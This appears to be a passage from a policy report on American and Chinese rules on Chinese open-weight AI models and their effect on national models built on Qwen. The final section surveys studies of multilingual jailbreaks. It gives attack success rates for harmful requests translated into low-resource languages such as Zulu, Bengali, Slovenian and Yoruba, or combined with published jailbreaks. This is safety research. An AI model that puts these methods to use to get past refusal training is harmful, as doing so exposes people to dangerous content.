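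For other Chinese developers, the secretary only has to consider a ban. The law defines a wider group of "covered artificial intelligence companies", which includes any AI developer based in China, but contractors may use these companies' models unless the secretary issues guidance against them. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) describes the wider group as though the ban already applied to it, but it is still right that contractors should expect to certify that they comply, and that a false certification can expose them to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

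Section 1532 covers "successor" models but doesn't mention derivatives made by other developers. One such derivative is the Arabic adaptation of DeepSeek-R1, which scored higher than Falcon-H1-Arabic. Another team made the final version, but most of its capabilities come from DeepSeek's work. A cautious contractor would avoid it, though the section doesn't clearly require this.

### The derivative clause and a model built on Qwen

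Section 1651 would close this gap. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that it would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Tencent. The ban would also cover models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from those developers' models through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

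The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 defence act on 8 December. Section 1651 will take effect only if the final act contains it, and negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions from one chamber.

Suppose an American defence contractor wants to translate Thai maintenance manuals for the Pentagon with SEA-LION v4.5, which AI Singapore made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Section 1532 allows this unless the secretary has issued guidance against Alibaba's models. Section 1651 would require the Pentagon to ban it. The ban would apply even though a Singaporean public programme did the fine-tuning, the contractor runs the model on its own machines, and Qwen's licence permits the use. The contractor could switch to the SEA-LION models built on Gemma or Nemotron.

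Other national models are harder to classify. The table applies the clause as Zhou summarises it.

| Model | Connection to a named developer | Covered by section 1651? |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.5 | Fine-tuned from Qwen | Yes |
| K2-Think (UAE) | Built on Qwen | Yes |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think (South Korea) | Image component closely matches Qwen's | Unclear |
| SEA-LION v3 | Qwen helped generate much of its instruction data | Unclear |
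| Apertus | Qwen wrote and graded some training answers | Probably not |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | Uses attention designs published by DeepSeek | Not for that reason |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the word "substantially". The EU's guidelines address a related question, when a developer who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties, and set the threshold at a third of the original compute. The Qwen edition of SEA-LION v4 used far less than that, so AI Singapore does not have those duties in Europe. Under the Senate's clause, such a small change would be good evidence that the model is still substantially Alibaba's.

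The clause would also be hard to enforce against distillation, because investigators would depend on the developer's own records. This puts developers that disclose their methods at a disadvantage. The Apertus team published how it used Qwen, which gives a contractor's lawyers a concern they would not have about a developer that did the same without disclosing it.

The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would bar all federal agencies, not only those in defence, from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also bar them from buying software that relies on those models. A company that sells a customer-service tool built on Qwen could lose the Department of Agriculture as a client, even if no other part of the product came from China. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security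 and security research. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Entity List proposals after Kimi K3

By the time Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, American officials were already accusing Chinese developers of stealing technology. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), a White House official objects to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Axios concludes that the administration was distinguishing this from ordinary distillation, which developers everywhere use. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

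One proposed punishment was to put the developers on the Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, but Americans can still use the company's products. Zhipu AI has been on the list since January 2025, and its GLM models are still widely downloaded. American engineers can also publish improvements to these models, because the EAR does not cover published information. A listing would change little under section 1532, which already covers any AI developer based in China.

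A listing can still hurt a developer by cutting off its chip supply and scaring off business partners. Zhou found no new listings over distillation by mid-October. Public comments by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, suggested that companies' own defences could make immediate government action less necessary, though Zhou notes that these remarks are not official policy. Anthropic reported that new limits on its service had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract. These defences seem to work to some extent. Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed, partly because of safeguards against distillation, a source told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

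### The remote access rule

Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to close this route. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

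BIS measures this power in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a score of about 15,800. The rule's threshold is 12 million, so it corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

BIS counts linked data centres together. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100 hours at half the chips' peak speed, so 760 chips would need about ten months. A Chinese developer can therefore train a fairly large model abroad without crossing the threshold, but only slowly. The 512 newer B200 chips that SK Telecom used for A.X K2 would exceed the threshold.

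Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it could still change the threshold.

This rule may affect national models more than any procurement ban does. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Projects that adapt Chinese base models would then wait longer for new ones, even though the rule doesn't mention weights. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. AI Singapore needed only 32 Nvidia chips to adapt the larger version of SEA-LION v4.8, but a Singaporean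 buyer now depends on its supplier getting a licence.

### The argument over restricting open weights

Supporters of restrictions mainly cite the risk of cyberattacks. The House report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter than Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, but it leaves banks and hospitals little time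 to prepare.

A ban on government purchases would not have stopped the attack in South Korea, because it would not have applied to the attackers. The cyber evidence supports testing models and strengthening defences more than it supports purchasing limits. Such limits make more sense as protection against hidden behaviour in a model or dependence on its supplier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives its weights away to sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telecoms. The House report adds that some new licences make large companies negotiate separate terms. Beijing may also restrict what its developers release abroad, under draft rules covered in the next section. Copies that users already have would keep working, so users depend on the supplier mainly for future versions.

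Opponents answered with a letter dated 27 July, signed by 179 AI companies and later by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon. Just Security describes it as urging officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, though another article on the same site, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, notes that the letter never mentions China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that opponents of a ban also argue it would mainly benefit American companies that sell expensive closed models. OpenAI and Google are among those companies, so their signatures suggest that companies that depend on cheap models were not the only ones worried about restrictions.

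The Atlantic Council compares the proposals to the US government's fight against strong encryption in the 1990s. It also gives an example of open weights helping defenders. After an attack on Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many open models, its staff used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse what had happened because hosted models had blocked the work. This is one case, but it shows a drawback of depending on services that can block requests.

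The China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. She is right about data leaks, since a copy of Qwen on an American company's own machines can run without sending anything to China. Her argument does not apply to misuse, or to faults and biases that developers trained into the weights.

An emergency order banning transactions that involve Chinese models, one of the options Just Security lists, would be the easiest restriction to challenge in court. The president would have to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose Berman Amendment protects the import and export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal courts blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly on this basis. There is a reasonable argument that the amendment also protects weights that anyone can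 download. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new statute, as it later did for TikTok, but a ban on downloading would still raise the question of whether it violates Americans' First Amendment right to receive information from abroad.

Requiring a government review before release is a middle course that suits open weights in principle, because nobody can recall them once they are published. At present, though, an American review would delay weaker models while stronger Chinese ones stayed online. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one trails the best closed models by about three months more than it does. The case for review would be stronger if American developers led in open weights or if China agreed to similar reviews. Until then, the US government can test Chinese models only after their release, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology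 did when it rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

The administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters' sources described the plan as a way to discourage use without new restrictions (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen, would have to post a notice. The plan would face the same difficulty as the Senate's clause, because a company that licenses a product built on K2-Think or SEA-LION may not know that the weights originally came from Alibaba.

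## China: the draft export controls of October 2026 and open releases

American rules limit who may use Chinese models, but the Chinese government can stop developers in China from publishing them at all. Until autumn 2026, the government let developers publish even models as strong as Kimi K3. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft covers the largest language models, but it restricts open releases less than most other exports.

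### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese developers turned to open weights when they were clearly behind. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe two shocks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese labs rushed to build their own models, and open-weight models quickly became central to the effort.

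Publishing weights helps a company in that position. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the attention DeepSeek won in January 2025 showed other startups how to attract investors and staff. A company with few chips also struggles to serve users while it trains its next model, and open release eases this problem because people who download a model run it on their own machines.

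Acceptance abroad is another motive for open releases. Zixuan Li, director of product at Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

These motives may not last. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan and that Moonshot AI plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. A company with money and foreign customers gains less by giving its best model away, and Kimi K3's licence already requires large resellers to negotiate.

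Open releases also benefit the Chinese state. The benefits Webster lists include goodwill, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on American developers' high prices. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open weights are a hedge against American limits on computing power and support China's own chip industry. By June 2026, Chinese models together ranked first in the world by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models (Securities Daily's *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (2026)).

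In July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in AI and, in the same speech, for security and controllability. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

### The draft's wording on large models

The ministries' Announcement No. 48, which appears in full in Xinhuanet's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), would add the 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with a licence. The table shows the main AI entries, mostly as Rong describes them.

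| Field | Banned | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Models that provide services after training on "important data"; core technologies of models that meet one of three criteria |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set performance levels |
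| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI processors and memory chips; technology for linking and running clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators |

"Core data" (核心数据) and "important data" (重要数据) are the two most sensitive grades in Chinese data law. The entries based on these grades apply to models of any size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes Yuyuan Tantian as a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

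For other large models, a company would need a licence to export the core technologies if the model meets any one of these criteria, which Rong gives as follows:

- 计算量≥10^26次浮点运算: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute.
- 参数量≥20000亿: at least 2 trillion parameters.
- 能力达到全球领先水平（排名前10）: capabilities at a globally leading level (ranked in the top 10).

The compute threshold is the same as in South Korea's AI Basic Act and the former American control on weights. Even Kimi K3 would probably need well over 100 trillion training tokens to reach it, so very large models will usually meet the parameter criterion first.

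Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Rong puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion too. Zhipu AI's delayed GLM-5.5, at about 3 trillion, would exceed the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. A developer could avoid meeting this criterion by building a slightly smaller model, which might be just as capable.

The cybersecurity entries could matter more than size. A general-purpose model that writes code well can often find vulnerabilities and write attack code, even if its developer never meant it to. If the ministries applied the ban on malicious-code technology to such a model, its developer could not publish it at all. The ministries would more likely reserve the ban for specialised tools, since a broad reading would cover most strong coding models. However, the short description allows either reading.

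The entries on agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks, raise a similar question. One criterion covers agents that can divide a job into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and carry out the steps with 90 percent success. Another covers agents that can choose among 200 outside tools with 90 percent accuracy. Much of this ability comes from the model's weights, so a developer could be unsure whether a model needs a licence even if it falls below all three large-model criteria.

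### Which top ten

The draft does not specify which rankings count. They may concern performance, use or efficiency, according to Reuters reporting in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

The choice of ranking makes a large difference. Uren notes that in July, Kimi K3 ranked first, second and third on three different lists. In the week of 16 to 22 November, it ranked 22nd on Arena, where people compare anonymous models' answers (ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026)). No Chinese model ranked higher there, although Rong counts DeepSeek V4 Pro among the world's top ten. Arena lists each version of a model separately, and Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places, so Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, would rank higher if each company counted once.

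A ranking by use could cover quite different models from a ranking by capability. Small models are cheap to run and can be very popular, so a 30-billion-parameter Qwen might reach the top ten by use without being among the most capable. The published wording refers to capabilities, which makes a ranking by use less likely. Rankings also change every week, so a developer would need to know whether the date that counts is the day it finishes training, applies or uploads the weights. A new model usually has no ranking until people can use it.

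### Services, installations and open releases

The commerce ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers to reporters, which cover most of the ways a foreign user might get a Chinese model. The table shows how these answers apply to a restricted model.

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
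|---|---|
| Foreign users send requests through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls on large models |
| A lightweight version runs on a user's own device | Outside those controls |
| A Chinese company installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Covered |
| A Chinese company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| A Chinese company trains or runs it on a foreign company's servers | Unclear |
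| A developer publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Someone uses or shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Suppose Alibaba has an unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters. Alibaba could sell answers from the model to a Malaysian bank without an export licence. It could also run the model in its own data centre in Malaysia under an automatic licence. If the bank wanted the model on its own machines, perhaps to protect customers' data, Alibaba would have to apply for an ordinary licence.

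Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research in China while companies sell access and operations abroad. The table fits that preference well and shows nearly the reverse of American law, under which hosted access caused the legal dispute over Anthropic's models in June and published weights are most clearly exempt.

Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. Researchers at major Chinese labs have asked whether the controls cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers, according to the Reuters report. To continue training a restricted model on rented machines in another country, a lab has to send the weights there first, which could require Chinese permission. The data centre also needs an American licence for the chips.

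### Whether the first upload is an export

The first upload of a restricted model's weights appears to need an export licence. The exclusion covers technology that has *already* (已) entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A separate provision grants automatic licences for "technology exports" in several situations, the first of which is open-sourcing AI technology. Open releases would not need that provision if publishing the weights were enough to exempt them from the controls.

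Under the two provisions, a developer therefore needs an automatic licence to publish the weights, but once they are published, anyone can copy them freely. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets the draft the same way.

The registration form that exporters must already use, however, seems to have been written with contracts in mind. Exporters must enter the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export, but an upload to a public website has no particular recipient or destination, and usually no price. Yet Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the registration and then released technology openly and licensed it abroad. Yuyuan Tantian does not identify the models, but its report suggests that companies and officials already treat open releases as something to register.

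In practice an automatic licence may be little more than a notice. The ministry says exporters can "basically" export as soon as they report (即报即出). The government still learns about a release before it happens. The same ministries could later remove open releases from the list of eased exports, and developers would then need ordinary licences.

The automatic licence probably does not allow the export of banned technologies. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for licences to export restricted technologies but may not export banned ones. A model trained on core data would then have to stay in China. If its developer published it anyway, the weights would be in the public domain, and the exclusion, read literally, would cover everyone else's copies. The developer could still be punished, but the ministries would have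 no more power to recall the weights than the European Commission has.

### Registration and the consultation

The licensing rules are only proposals, but a temporary duty to register took effect on 16 October. It applies to the 40 listed technologies until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad,
- licenses technology from China for use abroad, or
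- lets a foreign person or company become the technology's owner or actual controller.

The commerce ministry can add other cases. Exports that were already under way on 16 October also count, and each exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. An open licence such as MIT lets people abroad use the technology, so an open release fits the second case fairly well. Under the announcement, companies must supply information but do not have to wait for approval.

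The consultation closed on 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for a final catalogue. Developers kept releasing model weights in the meantime. Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 within a week of the draft (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)), and Moonshot AI released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

The final criteria may differ from the published ones. Liu and a colleague told Yuyuan Tantian that some AI entries had changed since an early draft a few months earlier, partly in response to companies' concerns. The companies now mainly want clearer operating instructions.

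### How China's chatbot rules affect downloaded models

China's main chatbot regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a copy of Qwen that a company runs in Jakarta, or a developer that publishes weights without offering a public service in mainland China. But most large Chinese developers do offer such a service, so they have to prepare their models to meet its rules.

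A Chinese technical standard from 2024 describes this preparation. Before launch, at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers should be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit is meant to prevent excessive refusals, which several of the national safety tests in earlier sections do not measure. The standard's list of unacceptable content starts with challenges to the political system.

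A developer can meet some of these requirements with filters, which stay on its own servers. It can also train the model to give acceptable answers, which changes the weights. If it publishes the weights it uses at home, foreign users are affected by rules that do not apply to them. Webster writes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" in their weights at release. Researchers have measured such content in several models, as a later section describes.

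Other Chinese rules do not change a model's weights. Rong mentions new rules on companion chatbots, which bar users under 18 from virtual romantic relationships and require a reminder every two hours that the chatbot is not human. A company can build the age restriction and the reminder into its app, so a downloaded model would not have them.

China's Supreme People's Court requires proof of fault before a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives developers a reason to test agent models carefully before launching them in China, and that testing would also benefit foreign users of the same weights.

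### Routine update, bargaining or a turn away from openness

A Chinese ministry spokesperson called the draft "a routine part of technology trade management" that targets no particular country (China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea also manage technology exports (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

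China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. The July 2025 revision added one technology, removed three and changed one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The procedure for the October 2026 draft is routine, but adding 40 technologies at once, with a registration duty from the first day, is not.

Rong sees the list partly as leverage in international talks on AI. The United States has tightened its chip controls, and a Chinese list gives Beijing something to relax in return. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). But leverage should come from restricting something the other side wants, and Washington has been trying to discourage the use of Chinese models. The controls on solar technology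 may be better leverage.

A recent takeover explains the ownership rules better. Manus, a startup that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks of the news and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Manus abandoned it in August. Under the new registration duty, which covers foreign ownership and control, the ministry would learn of a sale like this in advance.

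Others see the start of a turn away from open weights. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October 2026) describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for them. The strongest evidence for this view is a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with a bar on public release as one option. The October draft is much milder. It gives open releases an automatic licence, which is hard to explain if the ministry had already decided to end them.

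In an August analysis, Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban on open releases, because people in China must verify their identity to go online, the state watches the main platforms, and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. At the time, a joint American and British assessment rated leading Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber capabilities. Such a trigger now seems more likely, given the skill of Zhipu AI's newest model at building exploits and the attack on South Korean banks.

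Uren reached a firmer conclusion in July, predicting that the "golden age" of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending. The releases in October and November count against a sudden stop but don't rule out a gradual one, in which small models remain open while the ministries hold back the strongest. The draft includes most of the tools the ministries would need for this: size and capability criteria, advance notice and a licence that they could make harder to get.

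### What a halt would mean for countries that build on Qwen

A halt to new releases would not affect weights that people already have. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, and the draft excludes public technology. AI Singapore could keep using SEA-LION v4.5, and the UAE could keep using K2-Think, but neither would get a newer Qwen model to build on.

The draft's size limit would hardly affect national projects. SEA-LION v4.5 started from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, about 1.4% of the 2-trillion threshold. Alibaba could keep its largest models private and still use them to train small models for publication. National projects would lose little under such a policy unless their base models were on a top-ten list or had been trained on important data.

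A complete halt would be more serious. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in early December was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If the American lag stayed the same while the frontier kept advancing, American open models would match Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. From then on, the world's best open-weight model would be almost three months further behind the closed frontier than it is now. This estimate is of little use for small models for particular languages, where the loss depends on whether anyone else covers the language well.

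A team can switch to another base model, but switching has drawbacks. AI Singapore has already adapted Gemma and Nemotron with little computing time, though it had to accept that Nemotron's tokenizer is inefficient for some regional languages. A team that switches also has to repeat its safety tests, because the new model has had different safety training.

Lawfare compares dependence on Chinese models to Ethiopia's dependence on Chinese telecoms equipment. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some leverage. A model is much easier to replace than a telephone network, but the comparison is stronger for a country that also buys Chinese chips and cloud services. According to Rong, the draft would also require a Chinese company to get a licence to export the whole technology package for a computing centre with 10,000 or more accelerators.

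If open releases stopped, hosted access would probably continue, since the draft leaves APIs and apps outside the controls on large models. A government that chose Qwen for its low price could switch to the hosted service, but this would not work for a government that chose it to keep confidential documents on its own machines or to avoid a foreign "kill switch".

Beijing could also treat countries differently. The ministry promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making (Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Beijing could favour members through private transfers of weights, but not through open releases, which anyone can download. A country that received a model privately would depend on Beijing's approval for each new version.

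## Laboratory studies: whether models refuse harmful requests less often in other languages

A national model built on a foreign base model inherits refusal training that the base's developer probably did mostly in English. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models refuse harmful requests in other languages. The first studies found that models refused much less often in other languages than in English. By 2026, some open-weight models showed almost no difference, while others still answered far more harmful requests in translation than in English.

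### The first measurements

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, then sent them to two OpenAI models. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1 percent. The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe.

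| Languages | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium) | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) | 14.9 | 10.2 |

Requests in Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, got unsafe answers 28.3 percent of the time from ChatGPT and 12.7 percent from GPT-4, much worse than the average for its group. Adding a well-known English jailbreak increased unsafe answers far more than changing the language did. With the jailbreak, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 72 percent of requests in English and 81 percent of those in other languages.

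Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and had people grade GPT-4's answers. In the four low-resource languages, the attack success rate was 53 percent for Zulu, 43 for Scots Gaelic, 29 for Hmong and 16 for Guarani, compared with 1 percent in English. In the other eight languages it was at most 13.3 percent. The paper's best-known figure, 79 percent, counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages. This is a fair estimate of how often a persistent attacker could succeed by trying all four, but it overstates how often GPT-4 failed in any one language.

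*All Languages Matter* (2023), which tested four models in ten languages, also concluded that English safety training only partly carries over to other languages. OpenAI has since replaced the models in these studies. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) report in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* that single harmful requests in other languages now mostly fail, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still work.

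### Current open-weight models

The broadest recent comparison, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), comes from ETH Zurich and includes a national model. The researchers started with 200 requests from HarmBench and 500 from WildGuardMix, a public collection whose harmful prompts often use an adversarial framing. They used Google's Gemma 4 to produce variants of these requests in up to 60 languages and an OpenAI safety model to judge the answers. Schlag co-leads the Apertus project.

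The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column covers HarmBench requests combined with published jailbreaks.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | Under 0.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
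| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 31.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 30.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 24.6 |

Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss fail almost equally often in English and in translation. Llama fails more often in English, and Gemma's result depends on the set of requests. A developer who tested Olmo only on the English HarmBench requests would have found no failures and missed a failure rate of almost 14 percent elsewhere.

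Apertus learned from text in 1,811 languages, but its first version has some of the highest rates of harmful responses in the table, so wide language coverage in pretraining evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse. Version 1.5 is much better at refusing plain harmful requests. Jailbreaks still work on it about a quarter of the time, which is unsurprising since the Swiss team chose not to train the first version against them.

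The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of language, because the English columns use the original wording while the translated columns average up to fifteen reworded variants of each request. On the WildGuard requests, rewording alone raised the attack success rate by up to 3.7 points. That could explain Gemma's entire gap between English and other languages there, but not Apertus 70B's 11-point gap.

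The Zurich team also replaced some details in the requests with local groups, places and events. This lowered the attack success rate for most models. In the study of East and Southeast Asian prompts described earlier, cultural adaptation raised the rate every time. Developers still have a reason to test local versions, because when only one version of a request got a harmful answer in the Zurich study, it was the local one about 45 percent of the time.

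### Which languages have the widest gaps

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested models in twelve European languages, with 1,400 prompts in each. The results for two sizes of Llama 3.1, in percent, show how much a model's size can matter.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| German | 0.7 | 0.4 |
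| French | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Polish | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Slovak | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Czech | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Lithuanian | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Slovenian | 33.7 | 7.4 |
| Latvian | 34.6 | 5.6 |

The small model answered about a third of the harmful requests in Slovenian and Latvian, both official EU languages. The large one answered far fewer, though still more in those two languages than in any other. Because the team generated the prompts separately in each language, some of the differences between languages may come from the prompts. Gpt-oss-20b answered at most 2 percent of the harmful requests in each of the twelve languages, but it nearly always refused with the same stock English sentence, whatever language the user had written in.

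The amount of text available in a language only partly predicts how often a model refuses harmful requests in it. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful prompts into thirteen languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of them in English and 2.3 percent in French, but with 25 percent in Japanese and 29 percent in Korean, two languages with plenty of text online. In Yoruba, which has about 47 million speakers and few digital resources, it complied with 83 percent. Gemma 2 9B complied less often in every language except Spanish, with rates of 0.4 percent in English and 7.9 percent in Korean, but it too complied with more than half of the Yoruba prompts. In Polish, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 9.1 percent of prompts in this study and 2.3 percent in the study by Krasnodębska and colleagues, so the choice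 of prompts and judge affects the figures.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, used the same prompts to test the larger Qwen2.5 14B in three more languages. The model complied with 4.9 percent of the prompts in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik.

Spanish and Chinese may make little difference to refusal rates. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of English prompts into Spanish or Chinese and tested them on four models. Refusal rates shifted by 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points with Spanish and by at most 5.3 with Chinese. Only one of the eight shifts, for a Mistral model in Spanish, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

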